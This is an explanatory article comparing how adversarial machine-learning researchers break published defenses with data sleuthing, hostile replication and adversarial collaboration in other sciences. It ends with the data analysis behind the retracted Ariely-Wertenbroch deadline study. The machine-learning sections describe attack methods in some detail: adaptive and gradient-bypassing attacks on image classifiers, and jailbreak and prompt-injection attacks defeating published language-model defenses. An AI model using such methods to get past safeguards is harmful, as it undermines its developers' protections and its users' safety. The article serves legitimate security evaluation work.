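# Outside scrutiny of published research: broken machine learning defenses compared with data sleuthing, hostile replication and adversarial collaboration

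## Four ways of checking other people's published research

Outside scrutiny of published research means that people who had no part in writing a paper check it after publication. Every science relies on this in principle, but fields differ greatly in how often it happens and how colleagues respond to the people who do it.

Adversarial robustness is the branch of machine learning that studies adversarial examples: inputs, usually images, that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Researchers who publish a defense, a method meant to make a model resist such inputs, can expect others to attack it and publish the attack. A successful attack, called a break, shows that the defense fails under the conditions in which its creators said it would work. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes more than a decade of this as a "persistent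 cycle", and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) counts breaking as a substantial part of how the field evaluates defenses. For example, *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (March 2026) examines a family of defenses that give the model an extra "dummy" class to absorb attacks. It explains why standard attack programs overrate these defenses and supplies an attack designed for them.

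Psychology, biomedicine and economics have no such routine. Few people in these fields go through a colleague's data, and those who do mostly work in their own time. Retraction Watch, a website that tracks retractions, keeps a list of people known for this work. A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper. The list held a little over two dozen names in about early 2024, according to GIJN's *Why Investigative Journalists Should Report on Lax Oversight and Fraud*. The real number is higher, since some prefer to stay anonymous, but it is tiny compared with the number of people who publish.

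### The four practices

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) is the clearest example of defense breaking. It examined nine defenses accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and attacked each with the same kind of data and the same limit on changes to an image that the defense's own paper had used. Standard attacks compute a gradient, which is the direction in which small changes to the image raise the model's error fastest. In seven of the nine defenses that gradient was missing, random or useless, so standard attacks failed and the models looked robust. Some defenses, for example, cleaned up each image before classifying it, using a step with no usable gradient. Because a cleaned image is almost identical to the original, Athalye and colleagues could compute the gradient as though the cleaning step did nothing,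 and this was accurate enough for the attack to work. An attack designed with knowledge of a particular defense is called an adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defenses completely and one in part, and released their code. They also point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed.

Data sleuthing is the search for errors or fabrication in other people's published work, usually without pay or official authority. Some sleuths use forensic statistics to test whether reported numbers or raw data could have come from the study described. Others use image forensics, looking for duplicated, spliced or altered pictures. Mu Yang, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, spends up to 30 hours a week checking images, according to *Scientific sleuthing* (Grove, 2026). Yang once found the same graph, in different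 forms, in 72 papers that supposedly described different studies. Yang studies mouse behavior and knows little of the chemistry in many of the papers, but the technique is simple and often amounts to enlarging an image.

A hostile replication is a re-analysis or repeat of a study by outsiders who work without the original authors' cooperation and expect to challenge them. "Hostile" describes this relationship, not the critics' manners. Unlike sleuths, who check whether the data are real, these critics usually accept that the data are real and check whether the conclusion holds. In a well-known case from 2013, Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin examined the spreadsheet behind an influential study of public debt by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, and found a formula that left five countries out of an average. Reinhart and Rogoff had sent the spreadsheet on request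 but had no part in the re-analysis. Even polite replications involve some tension, which EASE's *How to make replication the norm* (2018), a summary of a comment in *Nature* by three economists, attributes to inherent conflicts between original authors and those who try to reproduce their results. Social Science Space notes that a replication can do considerable damage to a researcher's reputation, and that it remains unclear whether replicators have to consult the original authors or invite them to take part.

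In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree settle on a test in advance, run it together and publish the result together, often with a neutral arbiter. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman named the practice. *Teams of Rivals* (American Scientist, 2025) recounts a 2003 essay in which Kahneman complained about the acrimony of scientific disputes that have neither structure nor standards. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, he proposes joint research in place of the usual critique, reply and rejoinder.

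An early example concerned a puzzle about a woman called Linda. People who read a description of her tend to rate "bank teller and feminist" as likelier than "bank teller". That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig, another psychologist, argued that the error disappears when people are asked how many women out of a hundred fit each label, and that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as the two groups added together. Kahneman disagreed, and with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, they settled on wordings to test and wrote down their predictions. The error survived with some wordings and vanished with another. Hertwig and Kahneman still interpreted the results differently, but they published one set of results that both accepted.

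### Reproduction, robustness check and replication

People use "replication" loosely for three checks that test different things. In a hypothetical example, a psychologist gives 200 students a reading test. Half leave their phones outside the room and half keep them on the desk. The phone-free group averages 74 points and the other group 70, so the psychologist concludes that a phone on the desk lowers scores.

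In a reproduction, a second researcher downloads the replication package (the data and code that the author deposited) and runs it to see whether it gives the published numbers, here 74 and 70. If the program returns 72 and 70, something went wrong between the file and the article, perhaps a typing slip or a line of code that changed after the author made the table. A successful reproduction shows very little about phones, because the code would return 74 and 70 even if the psychologist had invented all 200 scores.

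A robustness check reanalyzes the original data using other reasonable choices. Suppose the psychologist dropped 15 students who finished in under five minutes, reasoning that they had not tried. Twelve of them were in the phone-free group, and all 15 scored around 50. Another analyst keeps them in, and the gap falls from four points to less than two, which chance could easily produce. The psychologist made no mistake, but the conclusion depended on a decision that most readers would overlook.

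A replication repeats the study with newly collected data. A third researcher recruits 400 other students and finds a gap of half a point. That casts doubt on the original claim but doesn't explain why the results differ. The first result may have been luck, or the two groups of students may differ in a way that affects the gap.

The best recent figures for all three come from SCORE, a program funded by the US defense research agency DARPA. In it, 865 researchers examined claims from social and behavioral science papers published between 2009 and 2018. The table gives the main results, from the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

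| Check | Data | Analysis | Result in SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Original | Original | Of 143 papers, 54% matched precisely and 74% at least approximately |
| Robustness check | Original | Other reasonable choices | Across 100 papers, 74% of re-analyses reached the original conclusion; 34% found nearly the same size of effect |
| Replication | New | Same question | Of 164 papers, 49% replicated by the usual standard of statistical significance in the same pattern |

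The reproduction figure overstates how much of the literature has been shown to reproduce, because it covers only papers whose data the analysts could get or rebuild. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) obtained the authors' data for just 146 of the 600 papers they sampled. About one in eight of the 600 was reproduced precisely, and nobody could check most of the rest. Data availability ranged from 54% in political science to 3% in education, with economics at 39%. When analysts had both data and code, 77% of papers reproduced precisely. When they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, only 11% did, though some of those failures may reflect the difficulty of rebuilding the data more than any error in the paper.

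Passing one check is also poor evidence that a study would pass another. The program's researchers found that the various measures of repeatability and credibility were only weakly related to one another.

### What peer review checks

Before publication, a journal or conference normally sends a paper to a few experts for peer review. They judge whether the question matters, whether the methods suit it and whether the conclusions follow from the evidence presented, but they seldom examine the evidence itself. In *Post-Publication Peer Review*, published in The Rheumatologist, a reviewer admits to not usually repeating an author's calculations and to assuming that actual data lie behind the tables and graphs. Uri Simonsohn, a behavioral scientist and data sleuth, told The Journalist's Resource, in an interview reprinted by GIJN, that a journal is "basically trusting you without any safeguards".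 *Open science practices among early-career human-computer interaction researchers in the US* reports similar habits in computing. Most of its interviewees with reviewing experience did not ask for data or code, because the conferences did not require it.

Limited time is part of the reason. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* cites a trial at the *British Medical Journal* in which reviewers without special training spent an average of 109 minutes on a manuscript. Reviewers also miss many of the errors they are supposed to catch. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an older experiment in which a journal planted nine major errors in reports of medical trials and sent the reports to 607 reviewers, who found 2.6 errors on average. Those errors were in the manuscripts themselves, and reviewers have no way to catch a mistake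 in a spreadsheet they never open.

Some journals, including the *American Journal of Political Science*, do have someone independently check the data and code, as *Functional R code is rare in species distribution and abundance papers* notes. But reviewers are volunteers, not detectives, according to *Peer review isn't sufficient to detect/deter fraud in science* (2026). At a workshop summarized in FABBS's *Highlights from NASEM Workshop on Scientific Integrity* (2026), the psychologist Simine Vazire similarly said that journals have limited capacity to detect errors. The errors therefore reach readers, who are not well placed to catch them either. Miske and colleagues observe that even skeptical readers ordinarily assume authors have reported their numbers accurately.

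The same is true in machine learning. ICLR's reviewers had accepted all nine of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues attacked, so better peer review looks like a poor explanation for why breaking defenses is routine in the field. Machine learning differs in what readers do after a paper is accepted.

### Misconduct, error and where a critique appears

Research misconduct is fabrication, falsification or plagiarism committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Honest error is anything that goes wrong without such intent or recklessness, however much damage it does, though the line is often hard to draw in practice. The National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions*, which presents a November 2026 report from the US science academies, recommends that journal editors judge whether a paper is reliable separately from any inquiry into intent. The report itself contained an honest error,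 and the academies delayed it by five days because some of its references gave authors the wrong first names (National Academies, *Statement on Publication of New Report*, 2026).

A critic who has found something can publish it in several places, which differ in speed and in who has to agree:

- A journal comment is a short critique that a journal agrees to print, often beside a reply from the original authors.
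- PubPeer is a website where anyone, under a real name or a pseudonym, can comment on a published paper. Sholto David, a British sleuth, has left more than 6,000 comments there, by David's own count in Grove's article.
- A blog needs nobody's permission. On Data Colada, which Simonsohn writes with Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons, Joe, Leif and Uri (2026), in *Data Falsificada #5*, set out what they regard as evidence of fraud in a 2011 article, using data files that the article's first author had sent them.
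- A preprint is a full paper that its authors post online before peer review, or without it.
- A retraction notice comes from the journal and not from the critic. It can follow quickly: Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026) describes one that appeared days after sleuths posted their analysis, although the study itself dated from 2002.

Defense breakers can also publish in the regular conference program. The 2018 breaks appeared in a paper at ICML, another leading machine learning conference, the same year ICLR accepted the defenses.

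### What chosen cases cannot show

The following sections compare cases chosen because they are well documented, usually because the criticism had consequences. For example, Retraction Watch's *Journal’s investigation into paper finds modern text in images* (2026) reported in December 2026 that a leading economics journal had retracted a paper on postwar Italy after a font specialist spotted anachronistic type in its images. A specialist who checked fifty such papers and found only period-appropriate type would not have made the news. Critics whose complaints journals ignore usually don't make the news either. Cases like these therefore cannot show how common fraud is, how often critics are right, or how often they suffer for their criticism.

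Counting retractions does not solve the problem, because the count depends on what sleuths flag and what publishers then do about it. Grove gives more than 14,000 retractions for 2023 and more than 9,000 for 2024, but the drop does not show that bad papers became rarer. Some publishers have retracted 90% of their papers that contain "tortured phrases" (garbled technical terms such as "fluffy rationale" for "fuzzy logic", a common sign of a worthless paper), while others have retracted only a tiny percentage.

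Estimating a failure rate requires a sample drawn without knowing how the checks will come out, as SCORE's researchers did. The 2018 break paper comes closer to this than most of the famous cases. Athalye and colleagues took the nine defenses at ICLR 2018 that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model and didn't come with a mathematical proof. They broke seven, counting the partial one, which gives a real failure rate for one conference in one year. Retractions and lawsuits in other fields usually lack a defined set of papers to count them against, but they do show who held the data, where the critic published, and how long the journal took to act in a particular case.

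## Machine learning: the repeated breaking of published defenses

The 2018 attack on nine ICLR defenses was one of a series. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who both worked on it, had defeated ten other methods the year before. A larger group broke thirteen defenses in 2020, and another group broke defenses for language models in 2025. Carlini, a doctoral student at Berkeley when the series began, co-wrote all four papers. Critics could keep doing this partly because other people can easily check whether an attack works.

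### How to check a break

A hypothetical image classifier sorts small color photographs into ten classes, such as airplanes and trucks. Each photograph measures 32 pixels by 32, and each pixel has red, green and blue levels between 0 and 255, so a photograph is a list of 3,072 whole numbers. Researchers design a defense for the classifier and report 60% accuracy when each number may change by at most 8. They got that figure by running an attack on 10,000 test photographs, of which the model still classified 6,000 correctly.

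An outsider then posts 10,000 altered photographs and says that the model gets only 500 of them, or 5%, right. Anyone who has the model can check this. They subtract each original photograph from its altered version to confirm that no number changed by more than 8, then run the model on the altered photographs and count the correct answers. They don't have to collect new data or judge the designers' honesty.

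The two figures don't contradict each other, because the claim behind them concerns the worst case. A photograph x with correct label y counts as safe only if the model f gives the right answer for every permitted version of it:

f(x′) = y for every x′ in which no number differs from x by more than 8.

Each number can take up to 17 values within the limit, so a photograph can have up to 17^3,072 permitted versions, too many to try. An attack searches for one that fools the model, so the accuracy left after an attack is only an upper bound on the true figure. The designers showed that it was at most 60%, and the outsider showed that it was at most 5%. The designers may have reported their result honestly but searched badly. An outsider's failed attack is likewise weak evidence that a defense works, because a better search might succeed.

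Defenses that use randomness are harder to check because the model can classify the same image differently each time. For two of these defenses, Athalye and colleagues applied a stricter standard, counting an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

### Ten detectors, 2017

By 2017 most attempts to make models classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, and several groups were trying to detect and reject the examples instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detection methods from the first seven papers to propose a detector. They considered three attackers: one who did not know about the detector, one who knew the method but did not have the trained detector, and one who had full knowledge of the detector.

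The attacker who knew everything about the defenses beat all ten detectors. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. Six did much worse than their designers believed even against the attacker who did not know about them, because a stronger standard attack could evade them. One method caught 99% of simple attacks, but when Carlini and Wagner switched to the stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

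Another detector worked only because its test images were handwritten digits, whose edge pixels are almost always exactly zero. Attacks tend to disturb these pixels slightly, and the detector was in effect picking up that disturbance. On color photographs, the difference between normal and attacked images disappeared. A method that switches off parts of the network at random held up better. On color photographs, it forced the attackers to make changes about five times larger, though still too small to see. Carlini and Wagner called it the only defense they had not completely broken.

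The attackers contacted the designers but still had no code for seven of the ten methods, so they had to rebuild those themselves. The designers could therefore object that the attackers had broken a poor copy, although researchers behind four of the seven papers did discuss their defenses with the attackers. Another natural response was to combine several weak detectors. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested this the same year and found that the combinations were not much stronger than their parts.

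### Nine defenses from one conference, 2018

The nine defenses came from the thirteen defense papers that, by Athalye and colleagues' count, ICLR accepted in 2018. *AI Has a Hallucination Problem That's Proving Tough to Fix* (Simonite, 2018) reported that three days after the conference announced its selection, Athalye, then a first-year graduate student at MIT, put up a webpage claiming to have broken seven defenses. ICLR posts submissions online during review, so the attackers could have started months earlier.

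Athalye and colleagues assumed full knowledge of each model and defense, except for the random choices some defenses make while running. They published their own versions of all nine defenses; only four of the nine teams had released complete code.

Some of the original tests had greatly overstated accuracy. One team changed the way the model reads color levels, combined this with adversarial training (training the model on adversarial examples) and reported 80% accuracy when an attacker could change each color value by up to about 8 levels. The new attack cut that to 30%. Adversarial training alone holds at about 50%, so the extra component had made the model weaker. Another team resized and padded images at random, and said a stronger attack covering many of the random choices was "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran an attack of that sort and cut accuracy from 32.8%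 to zero. Of the defenses they broke, the one that kept the most accuracy, on a classifier of handwritten digits, kept 55%.

The paper's footnotes include replies from two of the design teams. One stressed that it had never intended its detection method as a defense. The other thought its defense might be stronger against an attacker who did not know exactly how it reassembled images. Researchers from five of the seven defeated teams discussed their defenses with the attackers, who thank them by name. Athalye and colleagues later won a best paper award at ICML.

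### Thirteen defenses, 2020

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested defenses that should have been harder to break, because nearly all the designers had already tried adaptive attacks on their own defenses. The group chose defenses from papers accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, each illustrating a different idea. Where two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they kept one. They reported on every defense they had initially picked, so the results did not affect which defenses were included. They broke all thirteen, but because they chose the defenses to cover different ideas, this result does not estimate how often defenses fail.

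The attackers again assumed full knowledge, and this time the designers' code for every defense was public or available on request. Before submitting the paper, they contacted every team and offered attack code or adversarial examples so that the designers could verify the breaks. One team never answered. All the others agreed that the attacks worked, which would have been hard to deny because the check is so simple.

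One of these breaks almost matches the hypothetical example. Verma and Swami built a defense from several networks that each answer a yes-or-no question about the image. The combined answers identify the class, much as an error-correcting code recovers a garbled message. Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy against attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255. Tramèr and colleagues reduced that accuracy to below 5%.

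Verma and Swami's own results had contained a warning sign. Their model kept nearly 40% accuracy even when an attacker could change every pixel value by half the full range. That is enough to turn every photograph the same flat gray, and no model can then do better than chance, which is 10% with ten classes. The attack behind the 40% must therefore have been failing. But accuracy fell rapidly as the allowed change grew, and Verma and Swami took this as "crucial evidence" of genuine robustness. The attack failed because a series of logarithms at the model's output made the gradient numerically unreliable. Bypassing the logarithms and changing what the attack optimized lowered accuracy to below 20%, and a few standard refinements completed the break.

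None of the thirteen breaks needed a new technique. Tramèr and colleagues said the ideas behind the defenses might still have merit, but that showing this would require testing them against a much stronger attack.

Relations between attackers and defenders have often been cordial. The acknowledgments of *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) thank the designers of the defenses it attacks for answering questions and sharing their code. There was more friction over Glaze, a program that slightly alters artists' images to stop AI image generators from learning to imitate their style. When outsiders published a way to remove the protection, the Glaze team tested it and confirmed some of the claims, but objected that the method often damaged the picture. The team also rejected what it took to be the critics' main message, that imperfect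 protection is worse for artists than none, and compared Glaze to antivirus scanners and firewalls.

### Language models, 2025 and 2026

In a jailbreak, a user gets a language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to make the model act against its user. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defenses against jailbreaks or prompt injections, and they picked the twelve to cover a wide range of techniques. The fourteen authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Chawin Sitawarin, one of the fourteen, had helped design one of the defenses, as had Wagner.

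Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the designers had reported rates near zero. Against one defense, the success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Even the most resistant of four filters, which screen text for attacks, failed 71% of the time. The attackers' access ranged from full knowledge of a model to seeing only its replies. The attackers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks and defenses, the participants together always found an attack that worked, while an automated search did so 69% of the time. The percentages can't be used to rank the defenses, because the attackers tested each one using its designers' own procedure.

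These breaks are harder to verify than breaks of image defenses. No limit like 8 levels out of 255 separates fair attacks from unfair ones, and someone has to decide whether a model's answer counts as harmful. Automated graders can get this wrong, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) reports that researchers across the field struggle to define the goal formally, and that attacks have become improvised and dependent on people. Readers can still rerun a published attack, but they may disagree about whether it succeeded.

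In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) tested a jailbreak defense whose designers had reported that no attacks succeeded in some settings. Derya and Sunar's attacks succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations, with a high of 53.4%. They then proposed a replacement and attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked. The best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took thirteen times as much computation. This test is tougher than many designers run, but Derya and Sunar were still attacking their own defense, as nearly all of the thirteen teams in 2020 had done.

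Image classifiers are still not safe. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr and three others used standard attacks from about a decade ago on commercial AI systems that answer questions about pictures, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They made hundreds of attempts to get six models to misidentify people or miss sexual content, with success rates from 22% to 100%.

### The inheritance from security and cryptography

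Cryptographers worked this way long before anyone attacked a neural network. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned how it worked, as long as the key remained secret. Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs for the assumption that an attacker knows the design of a defense. They add that security researchers call something robust only if the strongest human attackers, with large computing budgets, cannot reliably get past it. By that standard, a break counts even if the attackers read the paper first or tried unusually hard.

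Cryptographers also hold public contests on these terms. In 1997 the US standards agency NIST invited designs for a new encryption standard. Entrants published their ciphers in full, then attacked one another's. A group that included designers of two rival entries, Serpent and Twofish, broke Deutsche Telekom's cipher MAGENTA at the same conference where its designers presented it. Wagner, who co-authored the 2017 and 2018 breaks, co-designed Twofish.

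Some of the attackers describe their own work in terms of computer security. Carlini describes working at the intersection of that field and machine learning, and presented a paper at the cryptography conference CRYPTO in 2020. In *Why I attack*, Carlini recalls looking for security holes in websites, reporting them to the developers, and moving on once they were fixed. An early one, in Berkeley's enrollment system, was Carlini's first experience of responsible disclosure, the custom of telling the owner of a flawed system before telling the public. Tramèr and colleagues gave responsible disclosure as their reason for contacting the thirteen teams in 2020. In a 2018 keynote, *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, the computer scientist David Evans described the general problem as one that information security has dealt with "for thousands of years".

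All this work comes from a fairly small circle. Carlini worked on all four of the large studies, and the record would be much thinner without him. But there is some evidence that breaking defenses is more than the habit of a few people. Another group independently published a very similar attack on one of the thirteen defenses from 2020, and Derya and Sunar, at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, had no part in any of the earlier studies.

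Researchers attacking image classifiers could also rely on programs to find strong attacks, which security researchers can rarely do. In ordinary computer security, according to Nasr and colleagues, people find most of the best attacks through ingenuity. Against image classifiers, simple programs that needed little computation did far better than any human could, so a critic could get a result by writing and running some code. With language models, the field has returned to the more usual situation, in which skilled people often beat the programs.

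### What held up

Two of the nine defenses from 2018 survived, and both were forms of adversarial training. In the better-known version, by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, each training step has two parts. The program searches for the permitted change to an image that raises the model's error most, and then adjusts the model to classify the altered image correctly. In symbols, it chooses the model's weights θ to achieve

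min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over permitted changes δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ].

Athalye and colleagues attacked this model but could not disprove its designers' claims. It kept 47% accuracy at the limit of 8 levels. Mądry's team had already run every check that Athalye and colleagues recommend for spotting a useless gradient. The other defense that held up kept only 15% accuracy at half that limit, but its designers had claimed only 16%.

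A model that gets half of its images wrong under attack is not secure. Athalye and colleagues also note that adversarial training is difficult on large image collections and gives limited protection against kinds of change that the model did not train on. Adding a component to adversarial training could make the model less robust, as the change to color levels had. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues, who by then included Mądry, attacked a model that combined adversarial training with a component meant to scramble the gradient. Its designers had reported 50% accuracy under attack, and the new attack reduced this to 0.16%.

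Certified defenses survive in a different sense. Their designers prove that no change within a certain distance can alter the model's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. One widely applicable kind, randomized smoothing, runs the model on many copies of an image with random noise added and takes the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the top answer has a probability of at least p₁, and the runner-up has at most p₂. The answer then cannot change within a radius of

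r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The designers estimate the two probabilities from samples, so the guarantee carries a small, known chance of error.

Suppose color levels run from 0 to 1, with σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1. Then r = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32. This radius limits the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a small photograph, each number can move by about 1.5 levels out of 255, far less than the 8 in the earlier example.

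An attacker cannot beat a valid proof, so critics of certified defenses question how much security the proof provides. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, point out that a certificate guarantees that a model's answer is stable, not that it is correct. A model that gave the same answer to every image would earn a certificate for all of them. An image that someone has already altered to fool the model can also earn a certificate. The usual certificates are unlikely to cover changes such as rotating the picture. Cullen and colleagues also argue that attackers who can see the certificates can use them to guide their search for alterations that fool the model.

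### The same mistakes again

Carlini and Wagner ended their 2017 paper by advising designers to use strong attacks, show that an attacker who knows the defense still fails, test on more than handwritten digits, and release their code. They admitted that much of this might seem obvious, but noted that most of the papers they had examined followed none of it. A year later Athalye and colleagues repeated many of the same points. Designers partly followed the advice.

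| Study | Designers who tried an adaptive attack | Defenses with code available | Defenses broken at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | Close to none | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | About a third | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Nearly all | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |

The figures for adaptive attacks are estimates by Tramèr and colleagues. The code counts are not quite comparable, because the 2018 count covers only complete public code, while the 2020 count includes code that designers supplied on request. Even so, designers clearly became more open and tested their defenses harder, and outsiders still broke most of those they examined.

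Tramèr and colleagues thought many designers had taken an adaptive attack that beat an earlier defense and run it without adapting it to their own defense. They partly blamed papers like their own previous ones, which showed the final successful attack but not the steps that led to it. They therefore wrote up the 2020 attacks as a kind of tutorial, starting from a first reading of each paper and including ideas that failed.

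That did not solve the problem. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, complained that a top computer security conference had "again" accepted a defense that simple attacks could break. The evaluation code contained a bug, and changing one line reduced the model's accuracy to 0%. The figures in the defense paper already contained enough evidence to show that the evaluation had gone wrong. When Carlini told the defense's designers, they proposed a new component to stop the attack. Reviewers at a security conference presumably know Kerckhoffs's rule, so ignorance of the security tradition can't fully explain the problem.

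In 2025, Nasr and colleagues judged adaptive testing of language model defenses to be "strictly worse" than testing in adversarial machine learning had been a decade earlier. Many designers checked new defenses against fixed lists of old attacks, or ran a general-purpose attack program without adapting it to the defense. Nasr and colleagues advise academic designers to spend some time trying to break their own defense by hand before publishing it, and to release it in a form that others can easily attack.

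## Psychology: the deadline study retracted after 24 years

Critics of a machine learning defense can often download the model and attack it, but critics of a psychology paper usually start with only the article and have to ask its authors for the data. One such request in 2006 eventually led the journal *Psychological Science* to retract a famous paper on procrastination in September 2026.

### The proofreading experiment

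In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch asked whether people set themselves useful deadlines. Ariely, a behavioral scientist now at Duke University, was then at MIT, and Wertenbroch was at INSEAD, a business school in France. In Study 2, they reported giving 60 students three texts to proofread, each about ten pages of computer-generated nonsense with 100 planted errors. Students earned 10 cents for every error they found and lost a dollar for every day they were late.

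The students were randomly split into three groups of 20. One group had to hand in a text every week, another chose its own deadlines within three weeks, and the third had to hand in everything on day 21. The weekly group found 136.1 errors on average and the day-21 group 71.1, with the group that chose its own deadlines in between. The groups ranked in the same order on punctuality and earnings. Ariely and Wertenbroch concluded that people set themselves deadlines and benefit from them, but less than they would from evenly spaced deadlines set by someone else. Many economics and psychology courses assigned the paper, and other authors cited it more than 2,100 times.

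### Twenty years with the data

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2006 | Kyle Hyndman, a doctoral student, receives the data files from Ariely's MIT email address |
| August 2023 | Hyndman, by now a professor, sends the files to the three writers of Data Colada |
| October 2024 | Ariely refuses permission to publish an analysis of the files |
| July 15, 2026 | Hyndman and the economist Alberto Bisin publish a failed replication of Study 2 |
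| July 20, 2026 | Data Colada sends draft posts to both original authors and the journal's editor |
| July 23, 2026 | Wertenbroch asks the journal to retract the paper |
| August 31, 2026 | Data Colada publishes its post on Study 2 |
| September 2, 2026 | Data Colada publishes its post on Study 1, and the journal retracts the paper |

Hyndman told Retraction Watch that he first wanted the files only to help his own research, and that his doubts about them grew over the years. The Data Colada writers looked at the files briefly in 2023 but were busy with a lawsuit another behavioral scientist had just filed against them. The journal had known about the evidence for six weeks, so the retraction was not as fast as it looks when counted from the first public post.

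For *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, Hyndman and Bisin (2025) recruited 124 people and registered their plan before collecting data. Deadlines made almost no difference. The F statistic for errors found, which compares the differences between groups with the variation inside them, was 0.18, and it needed to be about 3.07 to be significant. Only about 50 people finished all three texts, whereas everyone in the 2002 study apparently had. One original result did hold up, as about nine in ten of those who could set their own deadlines did so.

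Hyndman and Bisin asked Ariely for the original instructions in 2014, but he replied that he did not have them. In their replication, they ran the task on computers, doubled the payments and added a participation fee. They thought these changes were minor, but accepted that the changes, the passage of 20 years or the pandemic might explain the different result. A nearly identical run with 120 people in 2024 had also found no effect.

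### A refusal, and a failed replication that was not enough

Hyndman and Bisin had also found problems in the old files. An anonymous June 2024 draft of *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"* compared those files with the new data and noted missing correlations and strangely precise time estimates, two of the four problems that Data Colada published in 2026. The draft described the oddities as a "lack of robustness" and did not allege fraud.

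The journal's editors asked Hyndman and Bisin to show the analysis to Ariely and get his permission to include a summary. Ariely refused, arguing among other things that the files might not be the real data, and did not supply any others. Hyndman and Bisin removed the analysis and recorded the refusal in a footnote. They have since said that the files came with no stated restrictions on use. The editors' request let Ariely decide whether the journal's readers saw the criticism of his paper, though the editors may have had good reason to be careful about data of disputed origin. The Data Colada writers, who did not need permission, say the footnote prompted them to return to the files.

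Simine Vazire, the journal's editor-in-chief, told Retraction Watch that the failed replication alone "wasn't a basis for considering retraction or investigation". This is a sensible rule, because a journal that retracted every paper that failed to replicate would withdraw a lot of honest work. About half of the papers in SCORE failed to replicate. Which papers the journal withdrew would also depend on the measure of success it chose, since *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that thirteen measures gave replication rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

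A successful attack on a machine learning defense refutes its designers' claim, but a study and a failed replication of it can both have been done honestly. So critics needed the original data to show that the 2002 paper was unreliable.

### Four tests of the proofreading data

Uri, Joe and Leif (2026) first checked in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* that they had the right files. They reproduced all nine averages in the paper's main figure, all nine standard errors and six other averages in the text. That makes it hard to believe that the files were unrelated to the published study, although Data Colada acknowledges that earlier, unaltered versions may have existed.

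**The size of the effect.** Cohen's d expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much people within a group differ. Here

d = (136.1 − 71.1) / s = 2.5,

which implies a standard deviation s of about 26 errors. If scores in both groups follow bell curves, a random person with weekly deadlines would beat a random person with only a final deadline about 96 times in 100. By comparison, a random man is taller than a random woman about 90 times in 100 (d ≈ 1.8). Real proofreaders differ greatly in skill and patience, so two groups with different deadlines should overlap a lot. In the files they barely did: 18 of the 20 people with weekly deadlines found more than 100 errors, and nobody with only a final deadline did.

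An implausible effect justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that anything is wrong. Retraction Watch's *Journal retracts depression treatment study* describes a paper whose findings critics called "too good to be true". An independent panel recommended retraction only after it was unable to verify the data and analysis, and the paper's author disagreed with the verdict.

Of the 20 people with only a final deadline, 18 matched another person in the group exactly on the number of errors found in each of the three texts. The ID numbers in each matching pair were ten apart. For example, S1 matched S11 and S7 matched S17. The other two groups had no such matches.

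Real data can contain an occasional matching pair, but not nine among 20 people. If each person's score on each text were equally likely to be any of 20 values, and the three scores were independent, two people would match on all three with a probability of 1 in 8,000. Twenty people form 190 pairs, so only about one such group in 42 would contain a matching pair. Real scores on similar tasks tend to be correlated, which makes matches more likely, but that would not explain why the people in each pair were always numbered ten apart. Copying ten rows and pasting them below would produce that pattern.

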